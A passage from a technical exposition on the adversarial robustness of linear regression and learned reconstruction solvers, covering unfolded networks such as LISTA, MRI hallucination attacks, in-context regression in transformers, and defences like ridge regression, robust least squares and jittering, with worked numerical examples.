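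Knowing that a signal is sparse does not always lower the limit. Suppose we know that either the intercept or the slope is zero, but not which. A flat line at height 1 and a line of slope 1 through the origin both qualify. Their measurements differ by only (0.1, 0, −0.1), but their coefficient vectors are 1.41 apart. Every vector with two entries is the difference between two signals that each have a zero coefficient, so the limit is still 10.01. If we knew which coefficient was zero, the limit would fall to 0.58.

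*The troublesome kernel* (Gottschling, Antun and colleagues, 2020) proves a general result of this kind for reconstruction methods. If a method recovers two signals to within η, and their measurements are at most η apart, then some perturbation of size at most η moves the output by at least the distance between the signals minus 2η. The paper calls this fault a lack of "kernel awareness", because the difference between the signals lies in or near the kernel of A, the set of vectors that A maps to zero. It relates the fault to the restricted isometry property from compressed sensing, which keeps ‖Ad‖² between 1 − q and 1 + q times ‖d‖² for all sparse d, where q is below 1. If this property holds for vectors with 2k nonzero entries, the limit for sparse signals is at most 1/√(1 − q).

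Their main application is magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), where the scanner measures only some of an image's Fourier coefficients. A 256 × 256 image has 65,536 unknowns, and a typical scan might measure a quarter as many coefficients. In the standard model every nonzero singular value is 1, so ‖A⁺‖ = 1 and the shortest least-squares solution is very stable. But the kernel has 49,152 dimensions, so images that differ visibly can have almost the same measurements.

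In one example, Gottschling and colleagues add a small tumour of norm 0.4 to an image, which changes the measurements by only 0.0056. Any method that recovers the images with and without the tumour to within 0.0056 must have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 70. They trained a network to recover both, and small perturbations made it insert the tumour into the healthy image or remove it from the image that contained it. A classical sparse method did not make these errors, but it also failed to recover the tumour from clean data.

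### From ISTA to LISTA

Much of a solver's behaviour under attack depends on measurements that clean training data never contain. The simplest trained solver is a single matrix B, adjusted by gradient descent to reduce ‖BAs − s‖² over example signals. The gradient is 2(BAs − s)(As)ᵀ, so training changes only how B acts on the range of A. B's response to perturbations perpendicular to that range keeps its initial value, which is often random. In the line fit, training with enough varied examples takes B to the pseudoinverse if B starts at zero. If B initially maps a unit perturbation in the perpendicular direction to a vector of length 10 along v_min, it ends with a norm of 14.1, although it fits every clean example perfectly.

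An unfolded solver keeps the structure of an iterative method and trains its parts. Each ISTA step multiplies the current estimate by a fixed matrix M and the measurements by a fixed matrix B, then applies soft thresholding. A neural network layer has a similar form: it multiplies by a matrix and then applies a simple nonlinear function. In 2010 Gregor and LeCun fixed the number of steps and trained the matrices and thresholds on pairs of measurements and true signals. They called the result LISTA, for learned ISTA.

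In the version Sofer and colleagues use, each step t can have its own step size, threshold and matrices M_t and B_t. Standard training minimises the average squared error on the examples but does not force M_t and B_t to remain consistent with A, so the output need not minimise the LASSO objective or any other objective.

Auras and colleagues note that unfolded networks usually need less training data than networks with no built-in knowledge of A, and are faster than classical solvers because they take few steps. Running them for more steps than they were trained for typically produces severe artefacts. Such a network has no converged estimate, so we have to test its sensitivity at the number of steps used in training.

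### The trained solvers of Sofer and colleagues

Sofer and colleagues trained unfolded solvers on the sparse recovery problem described earlier, with 256 measurements, 1,500 unknowns and 5 nonzero entries. They compared three solvers:

- ISTA, run until it converged
- a five-layer LISTA with standard training
- Robust LISTA, the same network with adversarial training, which minimises the average loss under the worst perturbation that an attack can find within the budget

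The experiments used the same two sign attacks as before on all three solvers, plus the Carlini–Wagner attack with trade-off constants from 0.00001 to 1. Under the basic iterative method, LISTA moved furthest and Robust LISTA least, and Robust LISTA also did better under the other two attacks. These results are also reported as curves, so the order of the solvers is more certain than the size of the differences.

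The experiment was repeated with ADMM and a six-layer unfolded version of it. This time, the unfolded solver's estimate moved less than plain ADMM's after standard training, and adversarial training reduced the shift further. The three solvers ranked in the same order under the basic iterative attack and its Nesterov variant.

Adversarial training somewhat reduced accuracy on clean data. For small training budgets, Robust LISTA performed about as well as converged ISTA on clean data, and sometimes better. For larger budgets it performed somewhat worse, but the decline was about a tenth of the distortion that attacks caused. The adversarially trained ADMM solver performed worst of the three ADMM solvers on clean data.

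Adversarial training also lowered the LISTA networks' upper bound from Proposition 2 relative to standard LISTA, although nothing in the training objective rewarded a small Lipschitz constant. Because the bound is loose, this alone is weak evidence of reduced sensitivity, but the attacks also caused smaller shifts.

Sofer and colleagues do not explain why standard training made ISTA more sensitive and ADMM less. The lower limit for sparse signals may partly explain the ISTA result. A group of ten columns from their matrix typically has a smallest singular value of about 12.8, so a solver that recovers every signal with 5 nonzero entries has a Lipschitz constant of at least 0.078. Five untrained ISTA steps with the usual step size have a constant of at most √(μT) ≈ 0.041, so they cannot recover all these signals, whatever the penalty. To recover them all, the solver must become more sensitive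 during training.

The thresholds also suggest that ADMM needs much less correction from training than ISTA does. Each untrained ISTA step shrinks entries by μρ, which is about 0.000003 here, while the nonzero entries are typically around 0.5. Five such steps remove almost nothing, so the output is close to a partly converged minimum-norm least-squares solution, which spreads the signal over all 1,500 entries. Training therefore has to change the solver drastically, and it can set up to 13 million matrix entries to do so. ADMM's threshold is ρ/(2λ), which does not depend on the step size. With λ = 0.1 it is 0.05, large enough to remove small entries within a few iterations.

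This explanation is a conjecture, and the experiment cannot test it because converged ISTA differs from LISTA in both training and the number of steps. Attacking untrained ISTA after five steps and untrained ADMM after six would separate the two effects. Training each network several times would also show how much the order depends on the random starting point.

### Kouni's bound for adversarial generalisation

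A solver that resists attacks on its training examples may still fail when new ones are attacked. *Adversarial Generalization of Unfolding (Model-based) Networks* (Kouni, 2025) studies this difference in performance for ADMM-DAD, a network that unfolds the ADMM algorithm into L layers. All the layers share a learned matrix W, which is overcomplete, meaning that its N rows outnumber the unknowns. For each signal s, Ws should be sparse, with most entries near zero.

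With K training examples, the main result is that the gap between the average squared error under attack in training and its expected value on new data grows at most roughly like

√(NL log(1 + ε)/K)

The proof first bounds how far the attacked output can move when W changes. This limit grows exponentially with L and linearly with ε. Kouni then counts how many networks are needed to approximate every network in the class to a given accuracy. The error bound depends on the logarithm of that count, which is why L and ε don't affect it more strongly. Two earlier bounds for general networks grow in proportion to ε and to the product of the layers' norms.

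The printed formula is unreliable for small budgets. If the limit on the output has the form a^L(b + cε), its logarithm is the sum L log a + log(b + cε), not the product L log(1 + ε). That product falls to zero as the budget does, but a network trained on finitely many examples usually has some gap even without an attack. The full theorem does not have this problem.

The result also assumes that signals and outputs have bounded length with high probability, and that soft thresholding has derivative zero at its corners. The attack is a single gradient step of Euclidean length ε, so the bound does not cover the worst perturbation. The gradient of the squared error with respect to the measurements must never be shorter than some κ > 0, which enters the limit on the output as 1/κ². This condition fails whenever the network fits an example exactly, because the gradient is then zero.

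The shift can be large even when the gap is small. An example comes from Kouni's experiments, which use 32 × 32 greyscale images, 256 measurements of each and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The table compares ten-layer versions of ADMM-DAD and ISTA-net, an unfolded ISTA with an orthogonal W, on CIFAR10 images. Both networks were trained and tested under attacks of size ε.

| Network | ε | Error, clean | Error, attacked | Gap between training and test |
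|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM-DAD | 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.00002 |
| ADMM-DAD | 0.1 | 0.023 | 0.025 | 0.00004 |
| ADMM-DAD | 1 | 0.026 | 0.034 | 0.00012 |
| ISTA-net | 0.01 | 0.021 | 0.023 | 0.0070 |
| ISTA-net | 0.1 | 0.027 | 0.047 | 0.0055 |
| ISTA-net | 1 | 0.229 | 0.229 | 0.0015 |

ISTA-net's gap is smallest at ε = 1, where its error is about ten times as large as at ε = 0.01. The attack makes no visible difference at ε = 1, as we would expect from a network whose output barely depends on its measurements.

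The random noise has a typical length of 0.16, which gives a scale for judging the attack budgets. The attack at ε = 0.01 is a sixteenth of that length, so its tiny effect on ADMM-DAD is weak evidence of robustness. Only ε = 1 is well above the noise, and at that budget the attack raises the error by about 30 per cent. A stronger attack with ten gradient steps gave a similar pattern.

When Kouni increased N, the error fell on both clean and attacked images, for all three budgets and on two image collections. The theory does not explain this, since its bound covers only the gap and rises with √N. Kouni leaves the explanation to future work. The comparison with ISTA-net is weaker evidence for overcompleteness, because the two networks also unfold different algorithms.

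### The dispute over image-reconstruction networks

Antun and colleagues reported that tiny perturbations can cause severe artefacts in images from reconstruction networks. Genzel and colleagues doubted that this instability was inevitable, since many reconstruction problems have accurate and robust algorithms. They attacked both networks and total-variation minimisation, and found the networks resilient.

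Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of attack, because classical methods barely react to perturbations designed for networks but are sensitive to perturbations designed for classical methods. Auras and colleagues add that, in one study, the latter also worked well against networks. They expect the directions in which both kinds of method are weak to belong to small singular values of A, but leave this question to future research.

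Another difference is what counts as damage. Auras and colleagues show that for any convex penalty φ with weight ρ, the estimates s₁ and s₂ from measurements x₁ and x₂ satisfy

½‖x₁ − x₂‖² ≥ ½‖A(s₁ − s₂)‖² + ρD(s₁, s₂)

Here D is the symmetric Bregman distance of the penalty, which can be zero for two different signals. When the penalty is total variation, D is zero for two signals that jump at the same places and in the same directions, even if the jumps differ in height. In an experiment with 1,024 unknowns and 512 measurements, an attack visibly changed a total-variation estimate but preserved every jump and its direction. The method was therefore sensitive as measured by Euclidean distance, although it was provably stable as measured by D.

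In their summary of attacks on networks, Krainovic and colleagues report that worst-case perturbations do much more damage than random ones, but that in most problems the squared error they cause is roughly proportional to their energy. Least squares behaves the same way, with ‖A⁺‖² as the constant of proportionality. The networks appear to have a finite but possibly large sensitivity.

*Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, a newer study, shows how large it can be for a targeted attack. The study searches for a perturbation that adds a short white line to the middle of a network's reconstructed scan and leaves the rest unchanged. It allows changes of at most 0.000001 to each real component of the raw data and takes 150 gradient steps. The table gives the average change in two images made from the same data, as a normalised root-mean-square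 difference. The zero-filled image is made by setting all unmeasured frequencies to zero, and U-Net and VarNet are standard reconstruction networks.

| Network and scans | Change in zero-filled image | Change in network's image |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, knee, one coil | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| U-Net, knee, several coils | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| U-Net, brain, several coils | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| VarNet, knee, several coils | 0.02 | 0.42 |
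| VarNet, brain, several coils | 0.01 | 0.10 |

With one coil, zero-filling is exactly the pseudoinverse, so the first row compares a network directly with least squares. The same perturbation changes the least-squares image by about 1 per cent and the network's image by 17 per cent. Standard measures of image quality could not reliably distinguish the altered reconstructions from sound ones. The study did not include the same kind of attack on a classical method, so its results do not show which kind of method is more stable.

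Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems*, instead study the error that no method can avoid. For given measurements, their feasible set contains every realistic signal that could have produced those measurements with noise below ε. If all signals count as realistic and A has independent columns, this set is the ellipsoid described earlier. For measurements in the range of A, its diameter is 2ε‖A⁺‖, or 2.00 for the line fit with ε = 0.1. If only some signals are realistic, the feasible set contains only those inside the ellipsoid. Whatever a solver returns, its error is at least half the feasible set's diameter for some signal in the set.

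They prove that a method whose outputs are always realistic and consistent with the measurements cannot insert a false detail larger than the largest such diameter, and that a method that is too stable will insert small false details. The reason is similar to the one for exact solvers. If two signals have nearly the same measurements, a stable solver gives them nearly the same image, which must be wrong for at least one of them. They also present algorithms that estimate the diameters from example signals without using the true image, and test these algorithms on MRI and satellite images.

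The dispute is therefore more about what we require of networks than about the networks themselves. In the tumour example, a network can recover both images only by being very sensitive, and the classical method was stable because it missed the tumour. *Deep neural networks can stably solve high-dimensional, noisy, non-linear inverse problems* (2022) reaches a compatible conclusion. It shows that networks can be very robust relative to the noise when the noise is high, but it also notes strong evidence that they cannot be both stable and highly accurate.

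Training can also unexpectedly increase sensitivity. Gottschling and colleagues describe a large class of Fourier problems in which adding just two training examples, arbitrarily close to existing ones, destabilises a previously optimal network. They also prove that random noise causes such failures with nonzero probability, though that probability could be negligible. More persuasively, they found that the worst of 100 random noise vectors made one MRI network produce a false dark area.

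Some recent work on unfolding still tests only with random noise. He and Xiu (2026), in *Newton Deep Unfolding for Compressed Sensing*, report "strong robustness" for a network they tested with Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise. At the highest Gaussian noise level, the network scored 23.83 decibels, 0.44 more than the best competing method. Without noise, it led that method by 0.98 decibels on the same images, so the noise lowered its score more than the competitor's.

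An adversarial test would be especially informative here because the network imitates Newton's method. One exact Newton step reaches a least-squares solution, so a network that learned to take that step would lose the protection of early stopping.

### Transformers that learn regression from a prompt

Transformers, the networks behind large language models, can learn to do regression without an explicit solver. The prompt contains examples, each a row of A with its measurement, followed by a new row q, and the transformer has to predict qᵀs. Several studies have argued that transformers trained on many such problems carry out gradient descent or ordinary least squares internally.

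*Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with attacks on problems with 20 unknowns and 40 noiseless examples. The attacker tries to force a chosen prediction by replacing k examples, with no limit on the size of the change.

By changing the measurement in one example, an attacker can move the prediction of a transformer with a single linear attention layer to any value, as with least squares. Earlier work showed that this model performs one step of gradient descent with a fixed matrix Γ, so it predicts qᵀΓAᵀx. Changing measurement i by h moves the prediction by h(qᵀΓaᵢ), where aᵢ is row i of A written as a column. Unless qᵀΓaᵢ is zero, the attacker can choose h to produce any prediction.

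Larger transformers based on GPT-2, an early language model, behaved differently. Changing the row of A in one example was enough to bring the prediction very close to the target, while an attacker who could change only measurements usually had to alter several. Adding layers did not consistently make the models more robust. Longer prompts did when the number of altered examples stayed fixed, but not when the proportion stayed fixed. Extra data helps least squares under the same condition.

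Adversarial training worked surprisingly well. Transformers trained against attacks on three examples also resisted attacks on seven. Adding 100,000 steps of adversarial training to an already trained model worked about as well as training adversarially from scratch for 500,000 steps. Adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean data moderately when the attacks targeted measurements and very little when they targeted rows of A.

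The limit for exact solvers does not rule this out, because it comes from perturbations that lie in the range of A and so look like clean data from a different s. With 40 random measurements and 20 unknowns, two different values of s agree on at most 19 measurements, so an attacker must change at least 21 to imitate another s perfectly. If only 10 measurements are false, the true s still fits the other 30, while any other s fits at most 29. A solver could in principle ignore the false measurements and lose no accuracy on clean data, although finding the right s might take a long search.

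Anwar and colleagues also tested whether attacks carry over between solvers. Attacks designed for one step of gradient descent damaged the GPT-2-style models' predictions but did not force the attacker's chosen answer. Attacks designed for transformers made the transformers' predictions differ greatly from those of least squares, especially when the target was far from the true value. So even if these models match least squares on ordinary prompts, they behave differently on altered ones, and we cannot use ‖A⁺‖ to determine how far an attacker can move their predictions.

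Attacks carried over well between small transformers trained from different random starting points, but poorly between larger ones. Anwar and colleagues suggest that large models with the same design and training may learn different algorithms, though they acknowledge that their tests do not identify those algorithms. More recent theory, such as *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026), deals with classification, where the output is a category and the size of a shift in the estimate has no direct counterpart.

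## Lowering the worst-case shift and what it costs

No estimator that is exact on clean data can have a worst-case shift below ε‖A⁺‖. A defender who wants a smaller shift must change A or accept some error on clean data. Changing A is worth trying first, because it adds no error on clean data as long as the model still holds.

### Changing the measurements

Adding a measurement with weights a changes the squared length of the predictions for any s from ‖As‖² to ‖As‖² + (aᵀs)². The added term is never negative, so if the columns of A are independent, an extra measurement cannot lower σ_min.

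The new row a needs a sizeable component along v_min to lower ‖A⁺‖ much, because setting s = v_min shows that the new σ_min² is at most σ_min² + (aᵀv_min)². In the line fit, v_min is about (0.71, −0.71). A fourth measurement at time 1 has the row (1, 1), almost perpendicular to v_min, and lowers ‖A⁺‖ only from 10.008 to 10.006. A fourth measurement at time 2 lowers it to 1.87, and one at time 0 to 1.46.

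If the columns of A are linearly dependent, an extra measurement can increase the worst-case shift. With three measurements at time 1, ‖A⁺‖ is 0.41, but adding a fourth at time 1.1 makes the columns independent and raises ‖A⁺‖ to 16.5.

Moving the three original times to 0, 1 and 2 lowers ‖A⁺‖ from 10.01 to 1.09 with no extra measurements. Getting the same value by repetition would take about 84 readings at each of the original times. The table gives the worst-case shift per unit of budget for these designs.

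| Design | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| times 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 | 7.31 | 10.01 | 14.38 |
| the same times, 84 readings at each | 0.09 | 1.09 | 14.38 |
| times 0, 1 and 2 | 0.97 | 1.09 | 1.67 |

Unlike repetition, spreading the times out helps in all three cases.

Spreading out the times is risky because the straight-line model may not hold over the longer interval. If the true curve also contains a term c(t − 1)³, the fitted slope differs from the true slope at time 1 by c with the new times, but by only 0.01c with the old ones. Often the experimenter can't choose the times, and then the remaining options all introduce some bias.

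### Ridge regression and truncation

Ridge regression, also called Tikhonov regularisation, minimises

‖x − As‖² + λ‖s‖²

and its solution is (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹Aᵀx. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, show that this is ordinary least squares with extra rows √λ·I added to A and a zero added to x for each of them. In effect, the experimenter adds one invented measurement per unknown, each reporting that the unknown is zero. The attacker cannot alter these readings, but they are usually wrong.

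Ridge regression replaces the factor 1/σᵢ in direction vᵢ with σᵢ/(σᵢ² + λ). The new factor is largest at σᵢ = √λ, where it equals 1/(2√λ). The worst-case shift is therefore at most ε/(2√λ), however small σ_min is.

In the line fit, λ = 0.01 almost equals σ_min², so the bound is nearly exact and the sensitivity falls from 10.01 to 5.00. This λ also halves the estimate's component along v_min. Clean measurements of the line (1, 1) still give (0.998, 0.999), but those of the line (1, −1) give (0.50, −0.50).

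Any linear estimator whose matrix has norm at most C must lose at least a fraction 1 − Cσᵢ of the component along vᵢ, by the same reasoning as for approximately exact solvers. Capping the factors at C, so that each is the smaller of 1/σᵢ and C, achieves this minimum loss in every direction at once. In the line fit, ridge regression also achieves it along v_min, but needlessly shrinks the component along v_max by 0.17 per cent.

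Truncation replaces 1/σᵢ with zero for singular values at or below a cutoff. In the line fit, dropping σ_min lowers the sensitivity to 0.41 and removes the v_min component. Ridge regression reaches the same sensitivity at λ ≈ 0.235, where it keeps 4 per cent of the v_min component and 96 per cent of the v_max component.

Unlike ridge regression, truncation can make the estimate jump when the attacker changes A slightly. Here σ_min is just below the cutoff of 0.1, and a change to A of norm 0.0001 can push it above. For clean measurements of the line (1, −1), the estimate then jumps by about 1.41.

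Instead of fixing λ in advance, we can learn the factors from data. Burger, Kabri and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Learning Based Regularization of Inverse Problems*, derive the factors that minimise the mean squared error on clean signals with random noise. They are

σᵢΠᵢ/(Πᵢσᵢ² + Δᵢ)

where Πᵢ is the average squared component of the signals along vᵢ and Δᵢ is that of the noise along uᵢ. This is ridge regression with a separate λ for each direction, equal to Δᵢ/Πᵢ. If all the signal components have variance 1 and the noise in each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1, λ is 0.01 in every direction. An experimenter who already fits noisy data this way therefore gets some protection against an attacker as well.

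For problems whose singular values shrink towards zero, ridge regression also has a guarantee that does not depend on σ_min. It applies when s = AᵀAw for some w of bounded length, so s has only small components in the weak directions. The bias is then at most λ‖w‖ and the shift is at most ε/(2√λ). Choosing λ in proportion to ε^(2/3) makes both bounds proportional to ε^(2/3), which Burger and colleagues note is the best possible order for such signals.

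### Robust least squares

Ridge regression leaves the choice of λ to the experimenter. *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data* (El Ghaoui and Lebret, 1997) instead derives the penalty from a limit ρ on the attack. The attacker changes A by E and x by δ, where the Frobenius norm of [E δ] is at most ρ. The estimator minimises the largest residual that such an attacker can cause.

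Let (s, −1) be the list s with −1 added at the end. The altered misfit is

(A + E)s − (x + δ) = As − x + [E δ](s, −1)

The last term has length at most ρ√(‖s‖² + 1), since that square root is the length of (s, −1). A rank-one change reaches this length and makes the term point in the same direction as As − x, so the two lengths add up. The estimator therefore minimises

‖As − x‖ + ρ√(‖s‖² + 1)

The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) presents this as one of the basic links between robust optimisation and regularisation. If the residual is not zero, setting the derivative to zero gives the ridge equations with

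λ = ρ‖As − x‖/√(‖s‖² + 1)

where s is the robust estimate itself. El Ghaoui and Lebret describe this as a rigorous way to compute λ, and their algorithm takes about as much work as one singular value decomposition.

The resulting λ can be small even when the attacker can make the columns of A dependent. In the line fit with the original measurements and ρ = 0.1, where the attacker can do this, λ is only about 0.0014. With λ fixed at that value, the sensitivity is 8.8. With the noisier readings, whose residual is 0.5, λ is 0.029 and the sensitivity is 2.6.

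The method limits the residual, but a small residual does not imply a small shift. For clean measurements and any ρ up to σ_min, the estimator returns s exactly, because moving away from s by a vector d raises the misfit by ‖Ad‖, which is at least σ_min‖d‖, and lowers the penalty by at most ρ‖d‖. The estimator's Lipschitz constant is therefore at least ‖A⁺‖.

Chandrasekaran, Golub and colleagues (1997), in *Worst-Case Parameter Estimation with Bounded Model Uncertainties*, set separate budgets for the matrix and the measurements. With limits η on the norm of E and ε on that of δ, the worst-case residual is

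‖As − x‖ + η‖s‖ + ε

The budget ε only adds a constant, so it does not affect which s is best. If the attacker can change only the measurements, η is zero and the best s is the ordinary least-squares estimate. Robust least squares therefore offers no more protection against attacks on x than ordinary least squares does.

Knowing which entries of A the attacker can change makes the penalty more precise. If the attacker can change only the recorded times in the line fit, by a vector of Euclidean norm at most η, the worst-case residual is ‖As − x‖ + η|s₂|. The added term penalises the slope s₂ but not the intercept. El Ghaoui and Lebret also treat matrices with other known structures.

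An estimator designed for the worst case gives up accuracy when the actual perturbation is mild. *Robust Least Squares Methods Under Bounded Data Uncertainties* (2013) compares three regularised estimators over 1,000 trials, each with three measurements and two unknowns. The regret-based estimator minimises how far its error can exceed that of the best fit for the altered data.

| Estimator | Residual error, mildest perturbations | Residual error, average |
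|---|---|---|
| ordinary regularised least squares | 0.10 | 0.92 |
| regret-based | 0.24 | 0.91 |
| worst-case | 0.43 | 1.03 |

The worst-case estimator had the largest error both on average and under mild perturbations. The errors of the other two estimators increase more as the perturbations grow, but large perturbations were too rare in these trials for this to affect the averages much.

### Training a regression on perturbed rows

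Adversarial training of a linear regression gives the attacker a separate budget for each row of A. Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön (2022), in *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression*, study the case where each row aᵢ can change by up to ρ in the lp norm. The change shifts the prediction for that row by at most ρ‖s‖_p*, and the attacker can choose its sign to increase the error. Training therefore minimises

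Σ (|xᵢ − aᵢᵀs| + ρ‖s‖_p*)²

This problem is convex, so it can be solved without searching for attacks. For p = ∞ the penalty involves the l1 norm, and the solutions tend to be sparse, as with the LASSO. For p = 2 they resemble those of ridge regression, but the coefficients can shrink differently. On a dataset of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables, the ridge coefficients shrank gradually as the penalty grew, whereas the adversarially trained coefficients all dropped to zero at a budget of about 0.3.

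Adversarial training with a small attack budget can leave the estimate unchanged. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that when there are more unknowns than measurements and the rows of A are linearly independent, training against l2 attacks with a budget below some threshold returns the shortest s that fits the data exactly. That s is A⁺x, so an attack on the measurements moves it as far as it would without adversarial training. Ridge regression approaches this solution only as λ goes to zero.

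### Minimising the error under attack

To protect the unknowns themselves, we have to put the error in the estimate into the objective. Raj and colleagues do this for a linear estimator B by minimising the average over signals of

‖BAs − s‖² + γ‖B(As + δ) − s‖²

for the worst δ of length at most ε, where γ sets how much the attacked error counts. They assume that the signals have mean zero and uncorrelated components with variance 1. The cross terms then average to zero, and the objective becomes

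(1 + γ)‖BA − I‖_F² + γε²‖B‖²

The solution is the pseudoinverse with its factors capped. All directions with 1/σᵢ above the cap get the same factor

q = Σσᵢ/(Σσᵢ² + γε²/(1 + γ))

where the sums run over the capped directions, and the rest keep 1/σᵢ. In the line fit with ε = 0.1 and γ = 1, only the weak direction is capped, and q = 0.0999/(0.00998 + 0.005) ≈ 6.67. The estimator keeps two thirds of the v_min component and all of the v_max component.

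The formula assumes that the attacker uses one perturbation δ for all signals. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that this δ need not be the worst for any particular signal. An attacker who sees each signal can choose the sign of δ so that the shift adds to the bias. If the component along v_min follows a standard normal distribution, we can calculate the mean squared error in that direction for both attackers:

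| Factor for the weak direction | Clean | One perturbation for all signals | Sign chosen for each signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.01 (least squares) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 6.67 | 0.11 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 5.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 0 (truncation) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Against the stronger attacker, the filter reduces the error by only 9 per cent, and no other factor for this direction would reduce it much more. With this budget, the attacker's shift is about as large as the typical signal component, so little of the signal in this direction can be recovered.

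Raj and colleagues checked the formula by training a linear network on 20-entry signals with 10 measurements each, using a measurement matrix in which they had made two singular values tiny. The trained matrix differed from the predicted one by 2.4 per cent in Frobenius norm. For nonlinear networks, they trained a second network to produce a different perturbation for each list of measurements. With well-conditioned measurements (κ about 2), this adversarial training lowered the error even without an attack. With κ of 8 to 9, it made little difference on clean data, but its advantage grew with the perturbation budget.

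Krainovic and colleagues let the attacker respond to each signal and noise draw, but solve a simpler problem. In their denoising model A is the identity, and the signals lie in a known subspace with many dimensions. Let S be the average squared length of the signal and N that of the part of the random noise inside the subspace. For ε² < S, the best symmetric linear estimator projects the measurements onto the subspace and multiplies the result by

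α = [S − ε√(SN)/√(S + N − ε²)]/(S + N)

For larger budgets, the attacker can cancel the signal and the best estimate is zero. The average squared error on measurements with random noise but no attack is

SN/(S + N − ε²)

and rises steadily with the budget the estimator is designed for.

Suppose S = 1, N = 0.16 and ε = 0.5. Designing for the attack lowers α from 0.86 to 0.68. The error under attack falls by 10 per cent, from 0.64 to 0.58, while the error without an attack rises by 27 per cent, from 0.138 to 0.176. With no random noise, α stays at 1 until ε² reaches S and then drops to zero.

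Krainovic and colleagues also prove that jittering, which adds Gaussian noise to the measurements during training, gives the same denoiser if the noise level is right. This might not hold for other problems. For a linear estimator B and signals with uncorrelated components of variance 1, jittering with standard deviation w adds w²‖B‖_F² to the objective, which gives ridge regression with λ = w². The Frobenius norm depends on every singular value of B, whereas an attacker exploits mainly the largest. A suitable w compensates for this difference when all the nonzero singular values of A are equal, but otherwise jittering shrinks some directions more than necessary.

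For general A, Krainovic and colleagues conjecture the form of the best robust estimator and support it with simulations. In one test with singular values spaced evenly from near 0 to 1, jittering was only slightly worse than this estimator. With U-Nets, jittering matched adversarial training in robustness for image denoising and did better on clean images. For deblurring and MRI, it made the networks considerably more robust than standard training did, but less robust than adversarial training did. Networks trained with jittering also tended to produce smoother images, which can hide detail. Jittering takes about as much computation as standard training, while adversarial training multiplies the computation by the number of gradient steps in each attack.

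The noise level used in jittering needs tuning. Krainovic and colleagues cite a study in which a deblurring network trained with constant noise levels remained sensitive to l∞ attacks.

Burger and colleagues prove that adversarial training of linear spectral estimators is a convergent regularisation. With suitable parameter choices, the worst-case error for each fixed signal goes to zero as the noise level does. So the bias need not persist once the perturbations are gone, provided the experimenter retrains for the smaller budget.

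A more recent approach limits the average size of the attacker's perturbations over all signals. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Learned Reconstructions in Inverse Problems* (van Maarschalkerwaart, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker change the distribution of the measurements for each signal but not the distribution of the signals. Its bound on the worst-case error includes a penalty on the solver's Lipschitz constant C. Such a penalty arises because perturbations with a root-mean-square size of at most ε can raise the root-mean-square error by at most Cε.

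In the linear experiments, the learned matrix behaved like a truncated pseudoinverse, keeping about as many directions as the data actually had. Truncation adds little error in that case, because the signals have almost no component in the directions it removes. Keeping the signal distribution fixed also makes the estimator less conservative than the standard version of this approach, which lets the attacker change the signals too. The difference is largest for well-conditioned problems.

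### Limiting the rank of a learned estimator

Truncation removes the smallest singular values of A, whose reciprocals are the largest singular values of A⁺. Limiting the rank of a learned matrix can have the opposite effect. In *Theoretical Bounds on the Adversarial Robustness of Reduced-Rank Regression* (GameSec 2025), Choi and Alfeld consider a matrix M that predicts several outputs from a list of inputs. The attacker changes the inputs by up to c in Euclidean norm, so the worst-case shift in the outputs is c‖M‖. If the inputs are measurements and the outputs are the unknowns, M plays the role of A⁺.

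Their main theorem is that a rank limit leaves this shift unchanged. They argue that the restricted fit keeps the largest singular values of M and drops the smallest, so ‖M‖ stays the same. They also consider a defender who weights the outputs unequally, as described by a matrix V, and an attacker whose budget is an ellipsoid described by a matrix G. The rank limit then changes the damage by a factor between 1/(κ(V)κ(G)) and κ(V)κ(G).

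The proof assumes that fitting with a rank limit is the same as fitting without one and then truncating M. This is true when the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variances, but not in general. The rank-limited fit keeps the directions that contribute most to the predicted outputs.

The line fit is a counterexample. Suppose the intercept and slope are uncorrelated with variance 1, and each measurement has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. With plenty of training data, the full fit is ridge regression with λ = 0.01 and has norm 5.00. The best rank-one fit keeps only the v_max direction, which the measurements determine much better than the other direction, and has norm 0.41. The rank limit reduces the worst-case shift by a factor of 12. The bounds for unequal weights use the same step, so they also need the condition on the inputs.

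### Outlier-resistant losses

Statisticians often protect a fit against bad data by replacing the squared residual with a loss that grows more slowly. Huber's loss is quadratic up to a threshold k and linear beyond it, which limits how far any one measurement can move the estimate. This works against an attacker who makes large changes to a few measurements, but not against one who makes small changes to many.

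Suppose we take 100 readings at each of the three times in the line fit, and the ordinary residuals are all well below k = 0.05. Raising one reading at time 1.1 by 10 changes the least-squares slope by 0.5, but the Huber slope by only about 0.0025. An attacker with a Euclidean budget of 0.5 can spread a perturbation along u_min, changing no reading by more than 0.04. This moves the least-squares estimate by 0.50 and leaves every residual unchanged. Because the residuals all stay in the quadratic part of the Huber loss, the Huber estimate also moves by 0.50.

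Huber's loss can fail to limit the effect of even a single large error if that error affects an influential measurement. With only three readings, raising the last one by 10 moves the Huber line most of the way to the new reading, because tilting the line leaves smaller residuals than ignoring that reading would.

### Choosing λ from a budget and a tolerated bias

To choose λ, we need to know something about the signal as well as the attacker's budget. Suppose that ε = 0.1 and that earlier experiments show that the intercept and slope never differ by more than about 0.7. The component of s along v_min is then at most about w = 0.5. If we can tolerate a bias of b = 0.2, we need

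λw/(σ_min² + λ) ≤ b

and the largest λ that satisfies this is

λ = σ_min²b/(w − b) = 0.00998 × 0.2/0.3 ≈ 0.0067

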